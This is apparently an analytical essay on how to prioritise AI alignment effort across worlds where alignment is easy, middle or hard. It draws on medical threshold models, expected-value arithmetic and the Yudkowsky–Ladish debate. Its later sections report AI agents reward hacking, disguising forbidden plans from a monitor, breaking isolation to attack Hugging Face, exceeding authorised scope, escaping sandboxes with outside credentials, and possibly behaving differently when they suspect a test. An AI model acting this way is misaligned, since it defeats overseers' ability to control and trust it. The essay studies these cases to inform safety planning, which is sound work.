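In this model, a world is easy if the work people will do anyway is enough to pass its threshold, and hard if no amount of work they could do in time would be enough. In the middle worlds, extra work could bring the total past the threshold. As the field grows, some middle worlds become easy, so a newcomer finds fewer worlds in which one more researcher would decide the outcome.

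Diminishing returns are still an assumption. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a forum post, examines a popular formula that multiplies a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. The formula is true by definition, whatever the returns are. It gives a logarithmic curve only if we also assume that importance and tractability stay constant as spending grows. Cotton-Barratt argues that whole research fields should show roughly the same pattern as single problems.

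The Global Priorities Project describes one of the exceptions, a task that combines an unknown part with a long, predictable part that people must complete whatever happens. The chance of success stays at zero until they have done enough work to complete the predictable part, and then it may climb quickly. If alignment is like that, the thousandth researcher could raise the chance of success more than the tenth.

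Where returns diminish, past work changes the ranking. Suppose earlier research has cut the middle-world gain from 0.15 to 0.03, as happens in the threshold model when total work grows fivefold. The middle-world product falls to 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012, and hard worlds now come first at 0.0144.

That reversal needs both crowding in the middle worlds and doubt about the hard label. With crowding alone, the middle worlds' product would still be four times the original hard-world product of 0.003. But crowding lowers it enough that doubt about the hard label can reverse the ranking.

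The total that matters also includes future work. Cotton-Barratt counts everything people will do on a problem before they need the solution, so a neglected area may be a poor choice if many people are about to start working on it. If the deadline is close, even a busy area may be a good choice.

His own comparison shows how far this can outweigh probability. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford gave him estimates in 2015. Their median view was that AI was about a fifth as likely to arrive within twenty years as in the fifty years after that (a ratio of 0.22). But they expected the later problem to receive ten times as much work in total, and they thought that present-day work on the early problem would be 1.5 times as relevant, because people can see more clearly what a nearby problem requires. Multiplying the medians gives

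0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so extra work on the less likely scenario came out about three times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt then tried a second model, in which work done today attracts more work later. That favours the distant scenario, because it has more time to benefit from the growth, and the ratio fell to 0.66. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He also warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion. In the first model, multiplying the lowest answers to each question gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The dates used in 2015 now look less plausible, but the point about crowding doesn't depend on them.

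*A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* (2018), a forum post, uses the paper to argue that extra effort should go to plans for early AI. That is a firmer conclusion than the paper supports, and the post acknowledges that the paper largely leaves the question open and recommends a mix of strategies. One commenter asked why anybody should optimize for very short timelines if alignment is hard and most of the value comes from solving it fully. Worlds where AI arrives next year are neglected, but they may also be hopeless. The commenter suspected that the best targets were somewhere between the shortest and longest timelines, which applies the three-way rule to time instead of difficulty.

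The gain also depends on who is acting. Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start at once may do the most good by preparing for AI research to be fully automated by 2027. Funders probably do better to focus on 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully before new organisations exist and new researchers have trained. Similarly, the patients a surgeon could help most in a disaster might not be the ones a blood bank could help most.

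### One action in every world

An hour of surgery directly affects only the patient who receives it. Work on AI often has wider effects. A new law, a published method or a delay takes effect in whichever world turns out to be actual, so it has a gain or a loss in all three groups. The premise that effort aimed at one group does little in the others, which fits surgery, therefore often fails for AI.

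The worked example changes once actions replace groups of worlds as the things to choose between. The probabilities are the same as before.

| Action | Gain in easy worlds (0.3) | Gain in middle worlds (0.4) | Gain in hard worlds (0.3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research aimed at middle worlds | 0 | +0.15 | 0 | 0.060 |
| Slowing AI development | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.15 | 0.059 |

The second total is −0.006 + 0.020 + 0.045 = 0.059. The two actions have almost the same total, but a planner who ranked the worlds first would miss this. They would pick the middle worlds, find that research does three times as much good there as slowing down, and look no further.

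Small changes in probability can now change the answer. If one percentage point moves from the easy worlds to the hard ones, slowing becomes the better option, at 0.0607. When the choice was between groups, the answer didn't change until hard worlds were fifteen times as probable as middle ones. Two people whose estimates differ by a few points could agree that research does the most good in middle worlds and still reasonably disagree about whether to fund it or campaign for a slowdown.

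The entries for slowing need some defence, starting with the loss in easy worlds. If AI would be safe anyway, slowing it postpones its benefits. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that superintelligent systems could help people defend themselves against bioweapons, nuclear weapons and hostile AI. A delay therefore leaves people exposed to those dangers for longer.

Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) would make the loss much larger. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths. A sum that counts only the probability of a good outcome for humanity leaves out these deaths, so someone who gives them weight would have to add them separately.

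The gain from slowing in hard worlds depends on why those worlds are hard. If researchers would find a method given another ten years, the gain from a slowdown that provides those years could well be 0.15. If no method exists, a temporary slowdown mostly postpones the failure. If the hard-world gain is 0.01 instead, the total for slowing drops to 0.017, well below the total for research.

Bostrom's models show a similar pattern. He asks how long to wait before launching superintelligence, given an initial risk of disaster and a rate at which safety work reduces it. An early launch is best when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and usually also when progress is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The longest delays are best at intermediate-to-slow rates, where each further year still reduces the risk appreciably. However, if the initial risk is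 extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing, the best choice in the model is never to launch. Long delays are therefore justified mainly in a middle group of worlds, where time helps but not quickly, and a research planner will have labelled some of these worlds hard.

His results can't go directly into the table, because he measures success in years of life for people alive today. On that measure every year of waiting is a large loss, since many of those people will die before the benefits arrive. Someone who also counts future generations would generally accept longer delays.

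In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for slowing down AI development. It is a scenario that its writers recommend rather than predict, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a slowdown that each side can verify, with several companies in several countries advancing gradually instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, wants the companies to disclose everything except their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system.

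The authors' reasons apply to more than one group of worlds. They want extra time to keep AI under control, let governments work out policy, spread power more widely and soften job losses. Concentrated power and mass unemployment could do great damage even if alignment is easy. Someone who counts that damage as a bad outcome might change the −0.02 in easy worlds to +0.02, and slowing would then lead by 0.071 to 0.060.

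But a campaign for a slowdown may fail. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy even if the audience was probably not going to listen. The gains in the table measure what a unit of effort brings about, so they have to account for the chance of failure. If the campaign were only half as likely to succeed as assumed in the table, and its effects otherwise stayed the same, slowing would be worth 0.0295, half as much as research.

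### When a policy for hard worlds backfires

The most serious doubt about slowing is whether it helps in middle worlds. The author who called tractable worlds the most "affectable" worries that policies built for intractable worlds may be counterproductive if the actual world is tractable. The +0.05 in the table might therefore be negative.

Limits on AI development could make AI less safe. If one country imposes strict limits and its rivals do not, the least careful companies could catch up with the most careful ones, which obey, and the methods that would have made AI safe could be applied to the leading systems too late. Limits could also stop the building of advanced models that safety researchers need to test their ideas, while development continues in secret elsewhere. Bostrom also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

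If slowing changes the middle-world outcome by −0.05, its total is

−0.006 − 0.020 + 0.045 = 0.019

and research is more than three times as good. The gain in hard worlds is as large as ever. A single change of sign in the most probable group has removed two-thirds of the policy's value, although slowing would still be better than doing nothing until the middle-world loss reached almost ten percentage points.

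Research can also backfire, so the zeros in its row are favorable assumptions. If work on human feedback makes systems look safer than they are, it could lower the odds of a good outcome in hard worlds by hiding evidence that might have persuaded people to stop. A loss of 0.05 there would cut the total for research from 0.060 to 0.045, and slowing would lead again on its original figures.

The way people carry out a policy can change these entries. International verification, for example, directly addresses the fear that careful developers will fall behind careless ones. It would help most in middle worlds, even though the slowdown it supports helps most in hard ones. A campaigner who had given up on every group but one would have no reason to back it.

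## What changes when there is one patient with an unknown condition?

Suppose a triage officer has a hundred casualties, forty of whom will live only if treated. If treatment reaches all forty and works, it saves forty people. Giving middle worlds a probability of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of worlds can be saved, because easy, middle and hard worlds are rival descriptions of a single case. Work suited to middle worlds may change the outcome for everybody if the middle description is true, and may achieve almost nothing if it isn't.

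Large numbers protect a triage officer from bad luck. Even if nobody could tell which of 100 casualties were savable, and each independently had a 0.4 chance, the number of savable people would fall between 30 and 50 more than 95% of the time. Large numbers also limit the damage from bad judgement, because an officer who notices after ten patients that a rule is failing can change it for the other ninety. Alignment is a single case, so a planner who misjudges its difficulty has no other cases to make up for the mistake.

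In the worked example, research aimed at middle worlds raised the probability of a good outcome by six percentage points. If the research does no harm, this means there is a 6% chance that it turns a catastrophe into a success and a 94% chance that it makes no difference to the result.

### When risk matters

Expected value does not capture this contrast. Saving forty people for certain and taking a 40% chance of saving all hundred both average forty lives saved. Many people would still choose the certain forty because they are averse to risk, meaning that the first lives saved count for more in their ranking than the last. A simple way to represent this is to score each outcome by the square root of the number saved. The certain forty then score 6.3, while the gamble scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, the same as saving sixteen lives for certain. These figures are invented, and applying this reasoning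 to AI is an inference from general decision theory, not a published result.

It might seem to follow that a cautious planner should avoid betting on middle worlds. But nobody can offer humanity a certain 40% of survival in exchange for the bet. If the outcome is simply good or bad, then for any plan

expected utility = u(bad) + P(good) × (u(good) − u(bad))

where u is the value someone places on an outcome and P(good) is the probability of the good one. Aversion to risk can change the two values of u, but u(good) stays above u(bad), so the best plan is still the one with the highest P(good). A very cautious planner and a reckless one should rank the plans identically.

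Risk aversion can change which plan is preferable when some good outcomes are better than others. Suppose one plan gives a 60% chance of an excellent future, worth 100, and a 40% chance of catastrophe, worth 0. Another gives a 90% chance of a mediocre future, worth 60, and a 10% chance of catastrophe. The first plan has the higher expected value, 60 to 54. The second scores higher, 7.0 to 6.0, if we take the square root of each outcome's value before averaging. Someone averse to risk could therefore prefer a slow and costly route to advanced AI that someone who maximizes expected value would reject, even if they agree on every probability.

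Splitting effort between worlds is also not a form of insurance. An investor who buys many shares keeps the gains on some when others fail, but a funder who divides a budget equally between middle and hard worlds wastes half of it, whichever turns out to be actual. The good reason to split is diminishing returns. Without them, splitting gives a lower chance of success than putting everything on the better option.

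People may also dislike the thought of working for decades and changing nothing, which is an understandable reason for a researcher to choose a small project with visible results. But this concern is about the researcher's own role, and a doctor who felt the same way would prefer ten trivial cures to a good chance of saving one life.

### Treating before the diagnosis is certain

Medicine also has methods for single cases. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) distinguishes decisions made by groups, including many in health planning, from those made by an individual facing several alternatives. It counts most clinical applications as individual decisions. AI does not fit neatly into either category because there is only one case, as with a single patient, but many people decide what to do about it and everyone lives with the result.

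The closest parallel is a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. A traveller with a fever might have a virus that will pass on its own, malaria, or a disease that no drug can treat. The doctor has one patient and three possible explanations, just as a planner has one future and three groups of worlds it could belong to. If the malaria drug has mild side effects, the doctor may well prescribe it even though malaria is the least likely of the three, because only with malaria would the prescription matter much. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* describes clinicians treating malaria when it is not very probable but quick action could save a life.

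How probable does the treatable disease have to be? The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer answered this in 1975, in the paper that *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits with bringing the idea of a threshold into clinical decisions. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their equations. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, and let U1 to U4 be the values of four results:

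- U1: the patient has the disease and gets treatment
- U2: the patient doesn't have it and gets treatment
- U3: the patient has it and gets no treatment
- U4: the patient doesn't have it and gets no treatment

The expected utilities of the two choices are then

treating = p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

not treating = p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Now let B = U1 − U3, the benefit of needed treatment, and H = U4 − U2, the harm of needless treatment. Treating is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to

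p > H / (H + B)

Suppose the malaria drug raises the traveller's chance of survival by 0.50 if the fever is malaria, and its side effects lower it by 0.02 if it isn't. The threshold for prescribing it is then a malaria probability of 0.02 / 0.52, or about 4%. At a probability of 10%, nine in ten such patients would take the drug without benefit, but prescribing it would still raise the average chance of survival by 0.1 × 0.50 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.032.

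A harmful treatment requires a much higher probability of disease. *Piloting a new method* gives the example of chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, where clinicians want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before they start. The formula alone gives a threshold of 95% only if H is nineteen times B. The ratio is rarely that high for chemotherapy, so clinicians probably also want near certainty because they can examine a tissue sample first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extends Pauker and Kassirer's model to such cases by adding a second threshold, so that a doctor can choose between treating, testing and doing neither.

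The earlier comparison between middle and hard worlds was already a threshold of this kind. With B as the 0.15 that effort gained in middle worlds, and H as the 0.01 it gave up in hard ones, the threshold is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.15) = 0.0625

This is the same tie as before, at a probability of 0.9375 for hard worlds. H here is an opportunity cost. A doctor can often prescribe for two diseases at once, but a researcher who works on one problem has less time for another, so a planner has to count what the effort would have achieved elsewhere.

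The formula also applies to policies for hard worlds. If a slowdown would gain 0.15 in hard worlds and lose 0.05 in all others, it is worth attempting only when the probability of a hard world exceeds 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. A government with the same values might reasonably refuse to slow down at 10% and insist on it at 40%.

This model has weaknesses even in medicine. *How do physicians decide to treat* notes that doctors often weigh benefit and harm by intuition, as when they decide whether a sore throat is likely enough to be streptococcal to justify an antibiotic. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* points out that some harms are very hard to quantify. Its example is the psychological and social harm of removing both breasts from a woman who has not developed cancer but carries a BRCA1 mutation, which raises her risk of it.

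The probabilities are harder to estimate for AI. A doctor can estimate p for a feverish traveller from the records of earlier travellers, but there are no records of earlier civilisations to show how often alignment turned out to be hard. The doctor will also see many more patients, and over a career, a rule that maximises expected benefit will probably save more people than its rivals. Humanity has no such series of cases, so the argument for maximising expected value has to rest on something else. *Rational decision making in medicine* offers one possible reason, that expected utility is the only known theory of choice to satisfy all the mathematical axioms of rational decision. That may persuade someone who accepts the axioms, but it is less reassuring than a long record of patients who recovered.

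The same paper describes the threshold as a link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no decision to act. A doctor who prescribes malaria treatment at a 10% probability doesn't have to believe the patient has malaria. The doctor still records that the fever probably has another cause and watches for signs of it. Planners who act on the middle worlds can forget the difference between acting on a possibility and believing it.

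### Dead anyway if not

Suppose someone has a plan that works only if AI companies share their safety research. They doubt the companies will, but they think humanity is doomed otherwise, so they decide they may as well assume the companies will share it. They reason that all the value lies in the worlds where the plan can succeed. A medic who passes over a casualty with a black tag seems to reason the same way.

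Yudkowsky thinks this habit is a serious mistake. In April 2022 he argued that people who justify an assumption by saying "we're all dead anyway if not" rarely stop at one. They set aside each further unpleasant fact for the same reason. They end up planning for a world far less probable than they realise, and have usually lost count of the assumptions they made.

The count matters a great deal. Say the plan also needs AI to be at least a decade away, governments to agree on limits, researchers to learn to read a model's goals, and a clear warning to arrive in time. If each of the five assumptions has a probability of 0.3 and they are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

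0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243

or about 0.24%. A planner who thinks only about the latest assumption and takes the rest for granted would say 30%, which is more than a hundred times too high. Even if the plan were certain to succeed whenever all five held, it would add less to the chance of a good outcome than the 0.003 that work on hard worlds scored in the original example, where it came last.

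The assumptions may not be independent. If companies share their research, for example, governments may also find it easier to agree. Suppose the first assumption has a probability of 0.3 and each of the other four has a probability of 0.7 once the earlier ones hold. Their combined probability is then about 7%, roughly thirty times higher than if they were independent and each had a probability of 0.3. A plan with several conditions isn't necessarily hopeless, but its supporter needs to estimate the conditions together.

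A plan may reasonably rest on one convenient assumption. With the malaria figures, where each assumption has a probability of 0.3, a plan clears the 4% threshold with one assumption (30%) or two (9%), but not with three (2.7%). A commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky's post, recalled Yudkowsky allowing people to make such an assumption "approximately once", which is somewhat stricter than these invented figures.

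The phrase "dead anyway" also implies that H is zero, because a mistaken plan does no harm if nobody can survive when the assumption is false. The threshold is then zero too, and any plan passes, however far-fetched. But even a slightly positive H restores a threshold. With H at 0.001 and B still at 0.50, the threshold is 0.2%, and the plan with five independent assumptions barely clears it.

Yudkowsky thinks H is above zero because reality might violate some part of his pessimistic picture. In a September 2021 group chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a participant asked how he would redirect the researchers present. He answered that he didn't know, because he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could still hope for such a violation, which he called a "miracle", and prepare to use it. He called this preparation "Trying to die with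 more dignity on the mainline", where the mainline is the future he expected.

If survival depends on luck that nobody can predict, a desperate plan can do harm by using up the trust, money or people needed to take advantage of it. Later in the chat, a participant suggested stirring up public fear to make AI research harder. Yudkowsky worried that the public would also fear a project able to use a breakthrough in alignment, or that officials would turn the fear into a demand for a government AI built ahead of rival countries. He may be too gloomy about what public concern can achieve, but his argument is only that people should count such harms when weighing a plan, even if they are unlikely.

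### Dignity and log odds

In a 2022 post, Yudkowsky turned the phrase from the chat into a proposed strategy of "death with dignity". Some readers took the post for a joke because he published it on 1 April. But Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* in response, had heard him make essentially all the same points on other days.

Yudkowsky measures dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, which are the probability of survival divided by the probability of extinction. Each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or bit. Raising the probability of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%. The scale is meant for people who find it hard to keep working when even a doubled chance of survival rounds to zero.

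Using log odds doesn't change which plan is best if they are calculated from the overall probability, because a higher probability always means higher log odds. But calculating them separately for each group of worlds can reverse the ranking. Suppose one project raises the chance of a good outcome in hard worlds from 0.1% to 1.1%, and another raises it in middle worlds from 40% to 55%. The first adds about 3.5 bits in hard worlds, and the second adds 0.9 in middle worlds. Weighted by the earlier probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, the hard-world project scores higher, 1.04 bits to 0.35. Yet it adds only 0.3 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, while the other adds six. To avoid this error, the worlds have to be combined before taking the logarithm.

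### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepts the aim of raising the log odds and doesn't think his strategy differs from Yudkowsky's, but he objects to the slogan "dying with dignity". To most people it suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, and he found it demotivating. His alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, by way of a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix. An "out" is a draw that could still win a losing game. A player who is far behind will usually lose by trying to limit the damage, so a good player identifies the outs and plays as though one of them is coming.

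Suppose a card player will otherwise lose next turn, has twenty cards left in the deck, and could win by drawing either of two of them. Defending gains another turn but leaves no way to win. Setting up for the two cards gives a 10% chance of winning. The player "assumes" a lucky draw when choosing a move, while knowing that defeat is nine times as likely.

Ladish saw that people could use this to excuse the habit Yudkowsky condemned. He distinguishes comfortable improbabilities from things that must work for humanity to avoid extinction. He argues that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others seem unlikely to come together in time. He also expects people to spend much of their effort looking for outs, for example by searching for new alignment strategies or talented researchers, because they can't play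 to an out they haven't found.

The main objection in the comments on Ladish's post is that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all their outs in life. People who think they are playing to their outs are playing only to the ones they have thought of, and may ruin others without noticing. They can wrongly assume that there is no other way to win, without ever saying so, just by forgetting to ask whether there is one.

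A calculation shows how the mistake could happen. Suppose the one out a planner has found has a 2% chance of being real, and there is an 8% chance that a different one exists. If either out exists, humanity has a 30% chance of using it without the plan. The plan raises that chance to 80% for the known out, but antagonises so many people that it lowers the chance to 15% for the unknown one.

| Type of out | Probability | Change in the chance of using it | Product |
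|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.02 | +0.50 | +0.010 |
| Unknown | 0.08 | −0.15 | −0.012 |

The planner sees a gain of one percentage point. The true result is a loss of 0.2 points.

Another commenter noted that one of the player's outs may be that the next few turns go less badly than expected. In that case, ordinary sensible play is better than almost any gamble. Similarly, with AI, a world may only look hard, and desperate measures would then throw away a reasonable position.

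Another problem is that a card player decides alone, while many people may act on the slogan. One reader imagined a hundred people playing to a hundred different outs, often working against each other. Another worried that a plan to do enormous damage is much easier to invent than a plan to solve alignment, so even a few people who misunderstood the slogan could outweigh the many it helped. Ladish agreed that this was a legitimate concern, but replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. This is not very reassuring, since the cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people and injured many more.

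Ladish admitted that he knew of no outs, but he was working on things he thought one might require. He also thought that too few people were trying to make good plans, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. One researcher is not much evidence, and Ladish said he was unsure how large the effect was. If it is common, a pessimist's accurate warnings could reduce the number of people available to take advantage of good luck.

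### Which ways of acting "as if" hold up?

Acting on a treatable possibility is sound when its probability exceeds the threshold and the planner keeps the original estimate of that probability. The doctor with the feverish traveller and the card player both do this while recognising that another outcome is most likely.

Working on one necessary step also makes sense, though its value depends heavily on what other people do. Suppose success needs five independent things, each with a probability of 0.3, and a research group raises one of them to 0.6. The overall chance doubles, but only from 0.24% to 0.49%. If the other four were at 0.8, the same work would raise it from 12% to 25%. A group that chooses its step because survival requires it should therefore track the other four, and sometimes switch to whichever is furthest behind. If those four are at 0.3, treating them as already solved would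 make the group's work look more than a hundred times as valuable as it is.

Preparing for an unknown breakthrough is safer than betting on a particular one. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky wanted a team of trustworthy people who could run sizeable machine-learning projects without publishing the results. He thought any world lucky enough to get a breakthrough would plausibly need such a team to use it, so he wanted to build one before knowing what the breakthrough would be. A hospital that trains more nurses before an epidemic makes a similar choice, because nurses will be useful whatever the disease is.

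Cooperation is a special case, since acting as if it will happen can help to make it happen. The published chat opens with Yudkowsky remarking that pessimism about coordination between AI developers can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it impossible won't try. He credits the reminder to Andrew Critch, an AI researcher. In medicine, a doctor's expecting malaria doesn't make it the cause of a patient's fever, and Pauker and Kassirer's formula takes p as given. But a government that starts negotiating a treaty may raise its chance of success, even if the government doubts it will succeed. The size of this effect depends on the other governments, and confidence has no such effect on whether a training method works.

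A plan is unsound if it needs a convenient fact to be true, does damage if that fact is false, and excuses the damage because everyone would supposedly be dead anyway. The advice in *Different senses of alignment by default* to act as if alignment is tractable doesn't have to lead to such a plan. *Different senses of alignment by default* puts the probability that alignment is tractable at a little below 50%, which is high enough to justify any plan that would do clearly more good if alignment is tractable than harm if it isn't. A planner who also assumes that the leading companies will cooperate and that AI is a decade away has to multiply that probability by the chance that those assumptions hold as well.

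## Can anyone tell which group the actual world belongs to?

A doctor who suspects malaria can test the patient's blood. Planners who want to know how hard alignment is have no equivalent test, because the systems they worry about don't exist yet. They can only examine today's weaker models and estimate how much of what they find will apply to the later systems.

### What would count as a sign

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AGI, and she makes assessing how hard alignment is one of the project's main priorities. She suggests that alignment may be hard if developers struggle to get rid of deception, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants) or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). It may be easier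 if they find remedies that keep working as models get larger. She wants the project to track these signs and to be able to halt if it is not on course.

How far a sign should change anyone's mind depends on how much likelier it is in some worlds than in others. Take the earlier probabilities of 0.3 for easy worlds, 0.4 for middle worlds and 0.3 for hard ones. Suppose a new model would pass its safety tests with a probability of 0.95 in an easy world, 0.90 in a middle one and 0.80 in a hard one, where it might only look safe. These three figures are invented too. The overall probability of a pass is

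0.3 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.885

After a pass, the probability of a hard world is 0.24 / 0.885, or about 0.27, only three percentage points lower than before. A failed test would raise it from 0.30 to 0.52. Ten passes in a row would lower it to about 0.09 if the tests were independent, but the other nine tests would probably share any blind spot in the first.

A model might pass even in a hard world, partly because people can still check most of what today's models produce and penalise the bad behaviour they see. But they may be unable to judge the work of a much more capable system. Today's models may also be too weak to hide what they are doing for long, or to gain much by trying. Above level 3 of the ten-level scale, good behaviour is weak evidence anyway.

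### Ten failures that AI agents could fix

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report some of the most encouraging recent evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix, including deception, jailbreaks, reward hacking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. It then received the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks and tried again.

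The researchers tried to prevent methods from scoring well without really improving the model. They hid the test questions from the agents, along with one entire benchmark for each failure. A monitor read the agents' code and blocked methods that copied behaviour from a stronger model. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall.

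The agents made progress on all ten failures. Anthropic, which supported the work, reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top method for each failure also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Hastings-Woodhouse would count results like these as evidence that the problem is easier. But the original models had only about two to seven billion parameters, so even the larger ones were far smaller than the systems people worry about.

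The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method but no chance to revise it after seeing a score. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one, and it was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates its score. Chen and colleagues don't consider the contest fair, but they see it as evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

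A further test was closer to what companies would want to do in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the same ten failures in an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% may overstate how well the method works, because it came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 had been optimising against. In the main experiment, agents that optimised against a single benchmark produced gains that didn't generalise.

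Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that similar agents outperformed people at working out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a problem nearer the middle of the ten-level scale. People will need a solution to something like this problem to oversee systems more capable than themselves.

All this probably makes a hard world only slightly less likely. The first paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which are those that somebody has already noticed and learned to score. A hard world might contain many of those and still be hard because of others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other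 tasks.

It is also unclear whether people can trust research that agents do for them. The monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in a few it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. But Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and later ones might.

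More broadly, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that automated research could produce an overconfident safety assessment. Where people find the research hard to judge, optimisation favours the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents with the same training may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people. An overconfident assessment would make a hard world look like a middle one.

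### What a "low" rating covers

A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best score of any model so far on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios, and that it is much less likely than other recent models to overstep the boundaries it has been given.

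But "low" was an increase. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model, as "very low". Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The "low" rating is therefore evidence that the company sees little danger in its present models, but also that it is less sure of this than it was in July.

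The rating also covers only the harm that present models might do under present safeguards. A planner needs to know how hard it will be to align their successors, and the rating is compatible with any level of difficulty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases the rating partly on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm. Both claims could be true today even in a world where alignment is hard, and could stop being true as models improve.

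Anthropic also argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. A planner would learn more from that, but the company relies partly on its experience with earlier models, which is reassuring only if the next model resembles them. One limitation it lists is that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

An outside check would help. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic (METR, 2026). It studied how much the model could speed up AI research but did not try to assess the model's alignment.

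### Agents that went beyond their limits

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with many AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. METR thought their main motive was to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, the attack was something like reward hacking on a very large scale.

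In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved plans to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Both events make easy worlds less likely. OpenAI has plenty of money and strong commercial reasons to build agents that respect their limits, but its methods at the time did not achieve this. The events are much weaker evidence about whether the actual world is a middle or a hard one, because developers in a middle world would also see failures like these before fixing them.

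The Astra case is partly encouraging, because internal tests found a fault and the company held the model back, which is how trial and error should work. The Hugging Face case is less encouraging, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July but OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. People did find out, though, and Wentworth's argument is mostly about failures that nobody notices, which leave no incident reports to count.

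### A patient who may behave differently when examined

The newest figures show a large improvement, but there is a reason to doubt it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 after testing it in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program. The model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

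Yet Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, apart from Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic says this suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A rough calculation shows how much suspicion could explain. Imagine that Mythos 5.2 is as willing to leave the sandbox as Mythos 5 was, but never does so when it suspects a test. To bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%, it would have to be suspicious in about 92% of scenarios:

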